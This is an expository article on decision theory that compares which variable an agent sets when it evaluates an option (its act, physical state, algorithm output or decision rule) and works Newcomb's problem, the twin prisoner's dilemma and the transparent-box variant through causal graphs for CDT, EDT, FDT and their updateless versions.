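# Where a decision-maker intervenes: act, physical state or policy as the variable chosen in models of decision

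## Decision problems, causal graphs and interventions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among several options when it cannot be sure what each would bring about. In most versions of the theory, the agent works out what would happen if it took each option, then takes the one with the best prospects. To do this, it sets some part of a model of the world directly and works out what follows. That part could be the agent's bodily movement, the brain state or circuitry that produces the movement, the result of the agent's reasoning, or a general rule covering every situation the agent might meet. The variable that a theory sets in this way is its *point of intervention*.

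For most decisions, the advice is the same whichever variable the theory sets. It can differ when something matches the agent's choice without being caused by it, such as another person's prediction of the choice or the decision of someone who reasons in exactly the same way. Philosophers have argued over such cases since Robert Nozick published the best known of them, Newcomb's problem, in 1969.

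### Expected utility and the word "if"

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing after dull evenings of study is worth 1 to her, failing after them −8, passing after evenings of fun 5, and failing after fun −2. She reasons that fun is better than study if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and also if she is going to fail (−2 against −8), so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying affects it. If she is 90 per cent confident of passing with study and 20 per cent confident without it, weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

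The general formula for the expected utility of an act *a* has the same shape:

EU(*a*) = P(*o*₁ if *a*) × U(*o*₁) + P(*o*₂ if *a*) × U(*o*₂) + …

Here *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, U measures how much the agent values each one, and P(*o* if *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if act *a* were done. The arithmetic is simple, but the formula does not specify how to interpret the "if". The student could ignore this problem because studying is both a sign that she will pass and a cause of her passing.

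One event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads but has no influence on it. The probability that the second toss lands heads if the first does therefore depends on what "if" means. The first toss changes that probability when "if" is read as "given the news that", but not when it is read as "as a result of".

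Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads P(*o* if *a*) in terms of news, replacing it with the ordinary conditional probability P(*o* | *a*), the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) reads P(*o* if *a*) in terms of results. Gibbard and Harper (1981) give an early statement of CDT in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask of each act "what would happen if he performed that act", and they call the resulting propositions counterfactuals.

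*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an ordinary case in which the readings diverge widely. An agent may take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that she took the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were simply to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer.

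How much room does the "if" leave? Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a precise answer. He describes a large family of theories on which the value of an option is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. Each theory in the family needs a *supposition function*, which turns the agent's present probabilities into new ones for each option. Elga requires only that the result be a genuine probability function and that it give the supposed option probability 1. Conditional probability meets the requirement. So does a function built from counterfactuals, and so does one built from what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. (For that version, one works out the probabilities given the act under each dependency hypothesis, then averages them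 by how likely each hypothesis is.)

### Causal graphs, observing and setting

Causal graphs let one compute the contrast between news and results. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another marks a direct influence. No path of arrows leads back to where it started. The nodes with arrows pointing into a node are its *parents*, and each node has a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, from the values of its parents.

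Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, illustrate the idea with a garden. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet. (Their version also includes whether the pavement is slippery.) The probability of any full combination is a product with one factor for each variable:

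P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all days fall in a dry season and half in a wet one. It rains on 10 per cent of dry-season days and 60 per cent of wet-season days. A timer runs the sprinkler on 80 per cent of dry-season days and 20 per cent of wet-season days. The pavement is wet whenever it rains or the sprinkler runs.

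Suppose a passer-by sees the sprinkler running. In 100 typical days it runs on 50, 40 in the dry season and 10 in the wet. Rain falls on 4 of those 40 days and 6 of those 10, so the probability of rain, given that the sprinkler is on, is 10 in 50, or 20 per cent. Calculating the probability from only the days that fit the observation is called *conditioning*. It leaves every correlation in the model in force, so the running sprinkler is evidence of a dry season and therefore evidence against rain.

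Suppose instead that the owner turns the sprinkler on herself, whatever the timer would have done. Her action gives no information about the season, so all 100 days still count. Rain falls on 5 dry-season days and 30 wet-season days, and the probability of rain is 35 per cent, the same as before. This is an *intervention*, written do(sprinkler = on). One computes its effect by deleting the factor P(sprinkler | season) from the product and writing "on" wherever the sprinkler appears in the other factors. This corresponds to erasing the arrow from season to sprinkler in the diagram.

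| | Probability of rain | Probability of wet pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler observed on | 20% | 100% |
| do(sprinkler = on) | 35% | 100% |
| Sprinkler observed off | 50% | 50% |
| do(sprinkler = off) | 35% | 35% |

The last column shows why the difference matters to a decision-maker. A wet pavement is 50 percentage points more likely when the sprinkler is observed to be on than when it is observed to be off, but switching the sprinkler on rather than off raises the chance by 65 points. Observation understates the effect because days when the sprinkler is off tend to be rainy.

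Observing a variable and setting it differ most when a common cause completely determines both of its effects. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through a model with a hidden variable U, true with probability *p*, and two effects, X and Y, that copy it. Observing that X is true makes Y certain, but setting X to true leaves the probability of Y at *p*.

Textbooks sometimes describe an intervention as cutting arrows in a graph and sometimes as replacing a variable's rule with a constant. These are different operations, since a graph with its arrows cut does not record the variable's new value. In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, Makhija (2026) proved that both leave the same dependencies in place, and checked the proof by computer. Makhija also proved a theorem that matters more for decisions, which is that an outcome's value depends only on interventions on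 the outcome itself or on variables upstream of it. Which facts vary with an intervention therefore depends on where in the graph it is made. In a chain where A feeds into B, and C is always twice B, setting B to 7 makes C equal 14 and leaves A unchanged. Setting A instead would have changed both B and C, while setting C would have changed neither A nor B.

The graph has to be chosen before the effect of an intervention can be calculated, and *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) points out that the formula gives different results for different choices of network. Two people who agree on every correlation but draw the arrows differently can therefore disagree about what an intervention would do. A causal model must also specify how one would measure each variable and how one would intervene on it, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) state in *Characterising Decision Theories with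 Mechanised Causal Graphs*. This specification is obvious enough to leave unstated for a sprinkler, but much less obvious for an agent's own decision.

### Three test problems

The following problems all use one table of payoffs, and it is usual to treat the dollars as measuring utility directly.

| | The other party predicts or chooses "forgo" | The other party predicts or chooses "take" |
|---|---|---|
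| Agent forgoes the extra $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes the extra $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take both of two boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The contents will not change, and the agent knows all of this. In the causal graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw, the agent's predisposition influences both the decision and the prediction, which together determine the payoff. No arrow runs between the decision and the prediction.

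**The twin prisoner's dilemma.** Two agents in separate rooms, unable to communicate, must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. (In the table, cooperating is forgoing the extra $1,000.) Unlike in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the other player might be anyone, the players are psychological twins who reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know it. MacDermott and colleagues use a version in which the players are computer programs with identical source code, and an agent can find out what that code does only by making its own decision. Lewis argued in 1979 that a dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's act in place of the prediction.

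**Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.** Both boxes are now transparent, so the agent sees what is in box B before choosing. The predictor, as reliable as before, has put the million there if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *upon seeing both boxes full*. The agent sees that both boxes are full. Should it take the $1,000 as well? Yudkowsky and Soares take this variant from Gary Drescher. Its graph needs one more arrow, from the prediction to the decision, because the agent now observes the prediction's result before choosing. The prediction now concerns how the agent would respond to seeing both boxes full, a response that an agent whose box B is empty never gets to make.

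### Shared values, different perspectives

Advocates of the rival theories give conflicting advice on some or all of these problems, but they need not disagree about what makes an outcome worth having, as James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, showed in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). He used a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions (for instance, that whoever prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*), then there are probabilities and utilities for which ranking options by expected utility reproduces those preferences. Joyce's version is general enough to yield either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. He concluded that the two theories share an account of how to value prospects and differ about "the correct epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate its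 acts.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, finds the same disagreement in how one sets up a problem. Joyce's framework lists acts, outcomes and "states", which describe aspects of the world outside the decision-maker's control. But the theories disagree about how far that control extends, so a theorist who lists "box B is full" as a state has already assumed that the decision-maker doesn't control whether the box is full.

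Yudkowsky and Soares call the constraints on the "if" a *free parameter* in Joyce's theorem. Their functional decision theory (FDT) fills in this parameter by having the agent set the output of its decision procedure, whereas CDT has the agent set the physical act. They reasonably conclude that FDT is as much an expected utility theory as its rivals and can use Joyce's theorem. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT, because it holds for every admissible setting of the parameter.

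The parameter has limits. Elga describes two choices that an agent faces with the same beliefs. In one, she is rewarded for correctly endorsing or denying a deterministic theory of physics that she thinks is probably true, and she endorses it by raising her hand. In the other, she gets a large prize if that theory and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that she raises her hand now, and a small bonus for keeping it down. Causal decision theorists tend to say that she should raise her hand in the first case and keep it down in the second, since nothing she does today influences 1900. Elga proved that no supposition function gives both verdicts across all cases of this kind. So some combinations of advice are unavailable however one reads the "if", although a great many readings remain possible.

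### Which variable to set

In the garden example, the timer might also run the sprinkler next door. The owner could then turn on her own sprinkler by hand, which would leave the neighbour's unchanged, or reset the timer, which would turn both on. Both are valid interventions on the same graph, and she can tell which one she is making by seeing which device she is operating.

An agent facing a predictor or a twin has no such simple check. Its act comes at the end of a process, and the prediction or the twin's act is connected to an earlier part of that process. Whether these vary with the option in the agent's model depends on which variable the "if" sets. A verbal description of the problem does not usually specify that variable, and a more detailed physical description may make it harder to identify. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe that a sufficiently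 accurate model would contain no single node for "the agent's action", only a great many transistors or neurons from which the action arises. Someone has to decide which part of the model to treat as the choice. They also note that a deterministic agent will in fact take only one of its options, so a model of the others must depict part of the world doing something that it does not do.

To work out what would happen if it chose a given option, an agent could set any of four variables in its model: the act, the physical state behind the act, the output of the procedure the agent runs, or the agent's whole policy. The question is which one it should set, and whether anything settles that choice, such as a fact about what agents control, the rules for building causal models, or the results that agents get.

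## How the choice of variable changes the agent's counterfactuals

Two agents with the same causal graph, probabilities and payoffs can reach opposite decisions because they set different variables. Anna Salamon's LessWrong post *Decision theory* (2009) distinguished three kinds of agent by which variable each one sets.

### Acts, innards and outputs

In Salamon's account, the things an agent "could" do are the values of one node in its causal graph, and the agent works out what "would" happen by intervening on that node. The three kinds of agent differ in which node they use.

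An *action* agent sets its own act. An *innards* agent sets its physical circuitry, meaning whatever turns its sensory inputs into acts. An *algorithm-output* agent sets the result of the mathematical computation that the circuitry carries out. (Salamon also calls algorithm-output agents "timeless", after Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.)

In Newcomb's problem, the action agent takes both boxes because its act doesn't affect what is in box B. The innards agent takes one box because one-boxing circuitry would have led the predictor to put the million in box B. The algorithm-output agent also takes one box. But in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that runs the same computation and cannot examine the agent's circuitry, the algorithm-output agent cooperates and the innards agent defects.

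A reply beneath the post describes what each agent has to assume. The action agent must treat its act as uncorrelated with everything except the act's effects, so it gives the prediction the same probability whichever act it considers, even though it knows the predictor is usually right. The innards agent must treat its circuitry as uncorrelated with its opponent's. The algorithm-output agent must treat its output as uncorrelated with anything that does not follow from that output, which may include the outputs of merely similar algorithms.

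### One graph with three places to cut

Salamon drew a separate graph for each kind of agent. A commenter suggested combining them, with an arrow from the computation to the circuitry and another from the circuitry to the act. With a predictor and a twin added, the combined graph has these arrows:

- output → agent's state → agent's act
- output → twin's state → twin's act
- agent's state → prediction → contents of box B

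The agent faces Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma separately, with the payoffs given earlier. In each, the agent's decision procedure outputs either "forgo the extra $1,000" or "take it". Forgoing means one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent and the twin both run the procedure, so its output fixes both their physical states, and each state fixes an act. The predictor scans the agent's state and reads it correctly 99 per cent of the time.

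Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, uses an example adapted from Yudkowsky to explain why a mathematical result needs its own node. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have never been in contact, each build a machine that multiplies, and both enter 758,439 × 990,452. Before anyone has worked out the product, an observer should think its third digit is equally likely to be odd or even. If the Chinese machine then shows an odd digit, the observer should be nearly certain that the Mayan machine will too. But a graph with only physical nodes wrongly treats the two answers as independent once the observer knows the physical state of both machines, and so knows that both multiply correctly. Any shared history then adds no further information. Altair fixes this by adding a node for the product, with an arrow to each machine's answer.

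If the agent sets its act, the arrow from its state to its act is erased. The act affects neither the prediction nor the twin's act. If *q* is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Defecting likewise beats cooperating by $1,000, whatever the probability *r* that the twin cooperates.

If the agent sets its physical state instead, the prediction changes with it. A one-boxing state is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. A two-boxing state is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But the twin has its own state, which the intervention does not change. It still cooperates with probability *r*, so the agent does better by defecting.

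Setting the output changes both machines' states. The calculation for Newcomb's problem gives the same result as before, but the twin now does whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

| Variable the agent sets | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | $1,000,000 × *q* | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 | $1,000,000 × *r* | $1,000,000 × *r* + $1,000 |
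| Physical state | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × *r* | $1,000,000 × *r* + $1,000 |
| Abstract output | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the value of one-boxing for an evidential agent. This is a slip, since 0.99 × $1,000,000 is $990,000, the figure they give for a functional agent.)

In every row of the table, whatever lies downstream of the variable the agent sets varies with the choice, and everything else keeps the probability it already had. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both CDT and FDT in this way. A CDT agent imagines its act changing along with everything the act causes. An FDT agent imagines the output of its decision function changing along with everything that *subjunctively depends* on that output, including the behaviour of any physical system that computes the same function. They compare this to the philosophical distinction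 between types and tokens, with a CDT agent setting one token of its decision and an FDT agent setting the type. A word, for example, is a type, and each occasion on which someone writes or says it is a token.

In this graph, everything downstream of the act is also downstream of the state, and everything downstream of the state is also downstream of the output. Intervening further upstream therefore makes more of the world vary with the choice.

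### Where the three counterfactuals disagree

Intervening on the act, the physical state or the policy gives the same outcome for the option the agent actually takes. This follows from a property that statisticians call consistency. If an intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, nothing else changes. Sjölander (2026) states this property in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* for models in which an equation determines each variable.

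If an agent's procedure actually returns "take" and the predictor predicts this correctly, the agent gets $1,000 in each problem. Intervening on the act, the physical state or the policy gives different answers only when the agent asks what would have happened if it had forgone the extra $1,000.

| | Prediction | Twin's act | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff against the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
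| What actually happens | Take | Defect | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| do(act = forgo) | Take | Defect | $0 | $0 |
| do(state = forgo) | Forgo | Defect | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| do(output = forgo) | Forgo | Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent can't check these answers by looking at what it receives, because it receives $1,000 whichever of them is right.

Each of the three imagined worlds also contains something that the original graph rules out. When the agent sets its act, it imagines leaving the $1,000 behind while its circuitry is still that of a two-boxer. When it sets its state, it imagines giving a different answer from its twin, although both run the same procedure. When it sets the output, it imagines a mathematical function returning a value other than the one it actually returns. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this last supposition runs counter to logic, and they say FDT's main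 drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

An outsider could make similar interventions on a real machine. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a programmer who can edit the agent after someone has copied it, but before it acts, should make it defect, because the edit doesn't affect the copy. A programmer who writes the code before the copying should make the agent cooperate. Editing one copy corresponds closely to setting the physical state. Editing the shared code resembles setting the output, but not exactly, because the programmer changes which procedure the machines run, whereas the agent imagines a different result from the procedure it already has.

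### The same cut in a different graph

The verdicts in the worked example depend on its causal arrows as well as on which variable is set. Salamon notes that an innards agent will cooperate if having cooperative circuitry physically causes its opponent to cooperate. For instance, if the twin could scan the agent before choosing, there would be an arrow from the agent's state to the twin's act. An agent that sets its state would then cooperate with the twin, just as it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

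The twin need not be exact either. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used here, an agent that sets the output expects 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000 from cooperating and 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000 from defecting. Cooperation is better as long as the opponent matches the agent more than 50.05 per cent of the time. This opponent is easy to draw because its behaviour is defined directly in terms of the agent's. An algorithm that merely tends to agree with the agent's is much harder to draw, and Soares and Fallenstein leave open how to do it.

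Something can correlate strongly with the choice without varying with it in the agent's counterfactuals. One commenter on Salamon's post imagined a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on each person's forehead. People with a red dot have a mental defect that makes them answer "one box" to every question, while people with a blue dot have working brains and have always taken both boxes. The predictor has a perfect record. But if the dot does not come from the agent's act, circuitry or computation, all three kinds of agent will hold it fixed and take both boxes, which the commenter thought obviously right. If the circuitry produced the dot, however, an innards agent would take one box.

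An agent that sets its act can also end up one-boxing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor using ordinary statistical patterns and today's technology could predict well enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. In those cases the act has no influence on the prediction, and CDT recommends both boxes. But Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, participants could not tell whether they were real or simulated.

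A participant who might be the simulation has to allow that her act may determine the prediction. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and cares about what the real participant collects. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she is not, for an expected gain of $499,500. Neal concludes that CDT recommends one box here. The agent still sets her act, but the graph now has an arrow from the act to the prediction.

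### A node for the decision rule

The combined graph above was built by hand for one example. MacDermott and colleagues use a more systematic construction, the *mechanised causal graph*. Every ordinary variable gets one extra parent, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. A garden sprinkler's mechanism might be its timer settings. A decision's mechanism is the agent's *decision rule*, which specifies what the agent does for each possible observation.

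*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) builds such a graph by first giving every variable a mechanism, with no arrows between mechanisms. It then adds arrows into each decision rule from the other mechanisms that matter to the agent choosing it. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor makes her prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, so MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from that rule to the mechanism of the prediction. They no longer need a separate variable for the agent's predisposition. Setting the decision still doesn't change the prediction, but setting the decision rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

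In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's decision rule can be understood physically or logically. The twins share source code, which a computer must compile (translate into working instructions) before running it. On the physical reading, setting the agent's decision rule means changing the result of compiling the code on the agent's own machine. The source code is then a common cause, with separate arrows to the agent's rule and the twin's, so changing the agent's rule has no effect on the twin. On the logical reading, setting the decision rule means changing how the code compiles everywhere. The graph then needs an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's, because changing the agent's rule also changes the twin's.

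These readings match the two upper levels of the worked example. A decision rule read physically behaves like the agent's state, and one read logically behaves like the output. Observing pairs of twins would not show which reading is correct, because the two rules agree in either graph. The readings differ only in what would follow from an intervention on the rule, so they can't be distinguished until someone has said what that intervention would involve.

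MacDermott and colleagues can describe an experiment for the physical reading. A researcher would find agents similar to the decision-maker, randomly assign them decision rules and record what they receive. To learn the effects of acts instead, the researcher would have to assign acts at random from outside the system, so that the predictor could not foresee the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues have no such experiment for the logical reading, and they say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know.

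### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two features, which combine to give six theories. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a physical graph, or intervenes in a logical one. The second is whether the agent is *updateful*, evaluating acts given what it has observed, or *updateless*, evaluating whole decision rules without first conditioning on its observations.

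| Theory | What the agent does with its model | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and its observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act in a physical graph and conditions on its observations | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a logical graph and conditions on its observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
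| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the decision rule | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the decision rule in a physical graph | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the decision rule in a logical graph | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In the transparent-box column, every updateful theory recommends taking two boxes and every updateless theory recommends taking one, whether the graph is physical or logical. The type of graph does matter in the twin column, where updateless CDT and FDT intervene on the same node but give different recommendations because their graphs have different arrows leaving that node.

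Updateful FDT needs a further adjustment. Its agent sets the act but still expects the prediction and the twin's choice to depend on it, so MacDermott and colleagues reverse the arrow between the decision rule and the act. Choosing an act then logically determines which rule the agent has, so the rule and everything that depends on it are downstream of the act. A theory can therefore intervene on the act and still give FDT's advice in two of the three problems, if it changes the arrows.

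When we move from an updateful theory to an updateless one, the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and it stops conditioning on its observations. The first change alone can alter what CDT recommends. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent has observed nothing about the prediction, so it has no relevant observation to set aside. Yet CDT recommends taking two boxes and updateless CDT recommends taking one, as a table by MacDermott and colleagues shows. They remark that it is hard to find a reasonable problem in which choosing rules instead of acts makes a difference by itself, but their own table shows that this is true only of EDT.

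### Garrabrant's three axes

The six theories simplify an earlier scheme by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation with colleagues and two philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy, Garrabrant pictured decision theories as the corners of a cube. One axis runs from CDT to EDT, and another from updateful to updateless. The third is whether the agent takes itself to be a physical object or an algorithm. Garrabrant thought this third axis was the main subject of the FDT paper, and that most decision theorists had not really considered the algorithmic view.

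Three two-way distinctions would give eight decision theories, but MacDermott and colleagues reduce these to six by dropping the distinction between physical object and algorithm for theories that condition. They argue that evidence about what an agent decides here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. An agent that conditions will therefore take this connection into account whether it thinks of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory fits this scheme awkwardly. He meant it to be evidential and algorithmic, but it seems to differ from updateless EDT on some problems. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to count it as a theory that intervenes in a logical graph.

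The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether treating oneself as an algorithm just meant evaluating possible algorithms instead of acts. Abram Demski of MIRI replied that an agent cannot change its whole algorithm but does control its policy. Demski proposed replacing the physical–algorithmic axis with a choice among three things an agent could evaluate: the act of one instance of itself, the act of all its instances together, or a policy. Demski suggested that someone who accepted that they control all their instances, but didn't think about policies, would get Newcomb's problem right and be confused by the version with transparent boxes.

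That combination of verdicts resembles the updateful FDT row of the table. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier version of updateful FDT, but Demski had described it in the 2021 exchange as "basically" timeless decision theory. Timeless decision theory is the theory behind Salamon's algorithm-output agents.

Neither scheme has a separate category for intervening on the physical state. Updateless CDT is the closest of the six theories, since it one-boxes and defects as Salamon's innards agents do. The two can differ when the boxes are transparent. An innards agent that conditions on seeing the million holds the contents of box B fixed while it compares possible states of its circuitry, so it takes the extra $1,000. To one-box as updateless CDT does, it would also have to ignore what it has seen.

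## Intervening on the act

Causal decision theory has the agent set its own act and leave everything upstream of it alone. The most natural defence of this treats a choice as a small experiment. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines a disease that is rarer among people who take a certain substance. The substance may do nothing. Perhaps the people who take it care more about their health and exercise more, and the exercise protects them. Researchers could test this by deciding who gets the substance and who gets a placebo. If exercise explains the pattern, the pattern should disappear in the trial.

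Someone deciding whether to take the substance wants to know what it would do, just as the researchers do. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more likely to be tired. But her plan to colour her skin has nothing to do with her iron levels, so it would be silly to give up the costume for fear of fatigue.

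### One formula and two events

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used the distinction between observing and intervening to reinterpret the dispute between CDT and EDT. They argued that both camps can use the evidential formula, which weights each outcome by its probability given the option. On their account, the camps differ over whether the option is an event E, such as the agent's taking one box, or an action I that brings E about. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on E gives EDT's advice to take one box, and conditioning on I gives CDT's advice to take two.

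Glymour and Meek did not take a side. In a passage that Stern quotes, they wrote that the right advice depends only on what one believes about the causal character of the decision. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, however, thought it was common sense that agents should always regard themselves as intervening, and that interventions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey".

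Conditioning on I makes the prediction irrelevant because of an axiom of causal modelling, the *causal Markov condition*. Under this condition, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given the values of its parents. Two variables can therefore be correlated only if one causes the other, they have a common cause, or someone has conditioned on a common effect of both.

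The garden from earlier illustrates the last possibility. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, so the pavement is a *collider*, a variable at which two arrows meet. Suppose the owner tosses a coin to decide whether to run the sprinkler. The result alone is not evidence about the rain, but someone who already knows the pavement is wet and then learns that the sprinkler stayed off because of the toss can be sure that it rained.

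In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition influences both the decision and the prediction. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern defines an intervention as a cause of the decision that has no causes within the model and can set the decision to any of its values. If we add an intervention to the model of Newcomb's problem, it doesn't cause the prediction, and nothing in the model causes both. Every path between them passes through a collider, either the decision or the payoff, neither of which the agent has observed yet. The intervention and the prediction are therefore independent by the Markov condition. Although the predictor's record is evidence about what people do, it isn't evidence about what someone would do by intervening.

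An agent facing a predictor with such a good record has little reason to think that she is intervening. Stern offers the causal theorist a reply. Perhaps a choice is genuine only if none of the other factors under consideration causes it, and perhaps the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. If so, the agent can set aside the possibility that her choice isn't genuine when she works out what to do, even if she is almost certain that it isn't.

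Many causal decision theorists grant that one-boxers can expect to end up richer, and explain this by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, finds that explanation unsatisfying. If options are interventions, a causal theorist can agree that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off, since *intervening* to take two boxes has better prospects than intervening to take one. The argument then depends on what counts as a genuine choice.

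### Crystal balls and time travellers

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended Glymour and Meek's proposal to "exotic" problems, such as those with crystal balls or time travellers. These cases matter because the agent may have evidence about something her own choice affects. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, calls a belief about the future foreknowledge only if the future events cause the belief. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't qualify, but a belief based on a time traveller's true report might.

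Stern's *birthweight problem* shows how foreknowledge causes trouble for the argument from the Markov condition. An oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. She knows that underweight babies are more likely to survive if their mothers smoked, because the alternative explanation for the low weight is a dangerous genetic condition. She must decide whether to take up smoking, which she would find a bit unpleasant.

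Causal decision theory recommends against smoking, since smoking now cannot change the baby's genes. But the baby's weight is a collider, with arrows from both smoking and the genetic condition. The oracle's report therefore has the same effect as learning that the pavement is wet. If the woman intervenes to smoke, the genetic condition becomes less likely because smoking is now a likely explanation of the low weight. The formula therefore gives her a reason to smoke, even though she treats her choice as an intervention and knows what causes what.

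Stern lists several philosophers, including David Lewis, who think decision theory should handle such cases. Even if one dismisses this case as too strange to matter, there are other objections to treating choices as interventions that don't involve an oracle.

### Acts that leave no room for an intervention

A causal graph usually leaves out some causes of each variable. Modellers group these omitted causes into an *error term*, which must be independent of the causes that the graph includes. In the drug trial, the error term includes the money researchers pay participants to take the substance. An intervention works through an error term, and Schwarz objects that an agent's act may have no error term.

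Suppose that Newcomb's predictor makes mistakes only because she has imperfect access to the agent's disposition, and that the disposition fully determines the act. Then no omitted cause could make the act depart from the disposition, so it is impossible to intervene on the act. Schwarz thinks that the agent still has a real choice. The agent would lack free will that is independent of prior causes, but it is controversial whether humans have that, and almost nobody believes that robots do. Robots still face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program them.

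Even when an act has an error term, that term may not represent the agent's control over the act. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box, whatever her disposition. These fluctuations are independent of her disposition and determine what she does, so they are interventions in the technical sense. But she has no control over them, and they don't respond to her beliefs or desires. An agent who conditions on such an intervention is therefore evaluating an involuntary movement. The technical definition allows this because it identifies an intervention by its place in the graph, without requiring it to come from the agent's deliberation.

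Stern had already conceded in his dissertation that some agents should not think of themselves as intervening. If a predictor would be right in every possible case, no omitted cause can make the act differ from the prediction. The agent may be unable to intervene even if the predictor is fallible. For example, it might be right 95 per cent of the time and fail only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, which the agent can't arrange. Stern thinks agents in these cases still have a decision to make, provided they don't know what they will do and believe they will do whatever they decide. In his view, they should follow EDT's advice and take one box.

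An agent who isn't sure whether she is intervening could average the two calculations, weighting CDT's by her confidence that she is intervening and EDT's by her confidence that she is not. Suppose the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, a difference of $899,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. By this method, she should take both boxes only if her confidence that she is intervening exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9 per cent.

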